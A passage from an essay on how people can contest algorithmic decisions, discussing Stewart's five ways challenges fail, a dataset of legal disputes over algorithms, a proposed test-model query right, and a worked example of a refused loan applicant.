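Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from case workers who know the law and the field. This would cost money, and too many questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. But people could then choose the counterfactuals themselves, instead of leaving the organisation to pick convenient ones. They still couldn't discover how the invented lender treats immigrants this way, because its formula has no input for birthplace.

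### Where challenges break down

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, starts from an applicant much like the lender's, who knows why a lender refused her but cannot check whether it was right. Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- *Opacity.* The person receives no reason.
- *Explanation without evidence.* The person receives a reason but cannot verify it.
- *Evidence without a forum.* The person has proof and nowhere to take it.
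- *A forum without standards.* Reviewers can decide however they like.
- *Standards without remedies.* The person wins and nothing changes.

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had some access to evidence about the system, and one of the 11 in which they had none (a second count in the paper gives one of 13). How well the organisation had explained itself made almost no difference. Challengers with access won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none.

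These percentages are weak evidence that access helps challengers win, as Stewart largely accepts. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and one researcher did all the coding. Two coding rules also favour the result. Stewart included American regulators' enforcement actions if they had produced a consent decree, a settlement above $50,000 or a formal finding, so most were bound to count as successes. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with specific claims probably had stronger cases anyway. The list of failures is more useful than the statistics and does not depend on them.

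Stewart proposes that anyone who receives an adverse decision should have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model, where they could run up to 50 altered copies of their application. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer must then justify the difference. Organisations might make the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart also calls for unannounced checks by regulators.

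Stewart argues that a limit of 50 queries would stop people from mapping the model. This may be true of a complicated model, but the limit would not protect the lender's formula. An applicant who knew that the score was a weighted sum could work out the whole formula from their own score and three more queries.

### What the refused applicant would need

Stewart's list shows what the lender's three disclosures would give the refused applicant:

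| Possible failure | What the applicant needs | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The main reasons for the score of 36 | Explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | The address date and payment record that the lender used | Explanation, if it lists the values |
| | A new score with corrected records | Explanation, if it includes the formula; otherwise none of the three |
| | Comparison cases | Bias test, but only as totals for groups |
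| Evidence without a forum | A reviewer who can reverse the refusal | Purpose statement, if it says who can overrule the score |
| A forum without standards | A rule for when the reviewer must reverse it | Purpose statement gives the pass mark, but no rule for exceptions |
| Standards without remedies | A corrected file and the loan on its original terms | None of the three |

The applicant's chances of overturning the refusal depend on which fact the lender got wrong. If it was the date of the move, a tenancy agreement and the formula are enough to show that the score should be 60. That meets the lender's own pass mark, so a reviewer would find it hard to defend the refusal. If it was the missed payment, the applicant can prove the mistake with a bank statement, but the corrected score of 51 is still too low. They would also need evidence for overruling the score, and the purpose statement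 says only that loan officers may overrule a score and must record why.

Comparison cases could help with that, and the most useful are those in which loan officers approved people with scores below 60. If officers had accepted a steady rental history from a local applicant with 51 points, this applicant could ask them to accept the same from someone born abroad. The officers' recorded reasons would show this, but they are in other people's files, so the lender would have to remove identifying details before sharing them.

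An immigrant whose records are all correct has the hardest case, because they have to challenge the rule itself. They can start from the 20-point gap in approvals shown by the bias test. A regulator or court might then make the lender stop counting years at an address beyond the second. That could help many immigrants, but this applicant has lived at the address for only one year and would still score 36. They would get the loan only if the lender also lowered its pass mark by 24 points.
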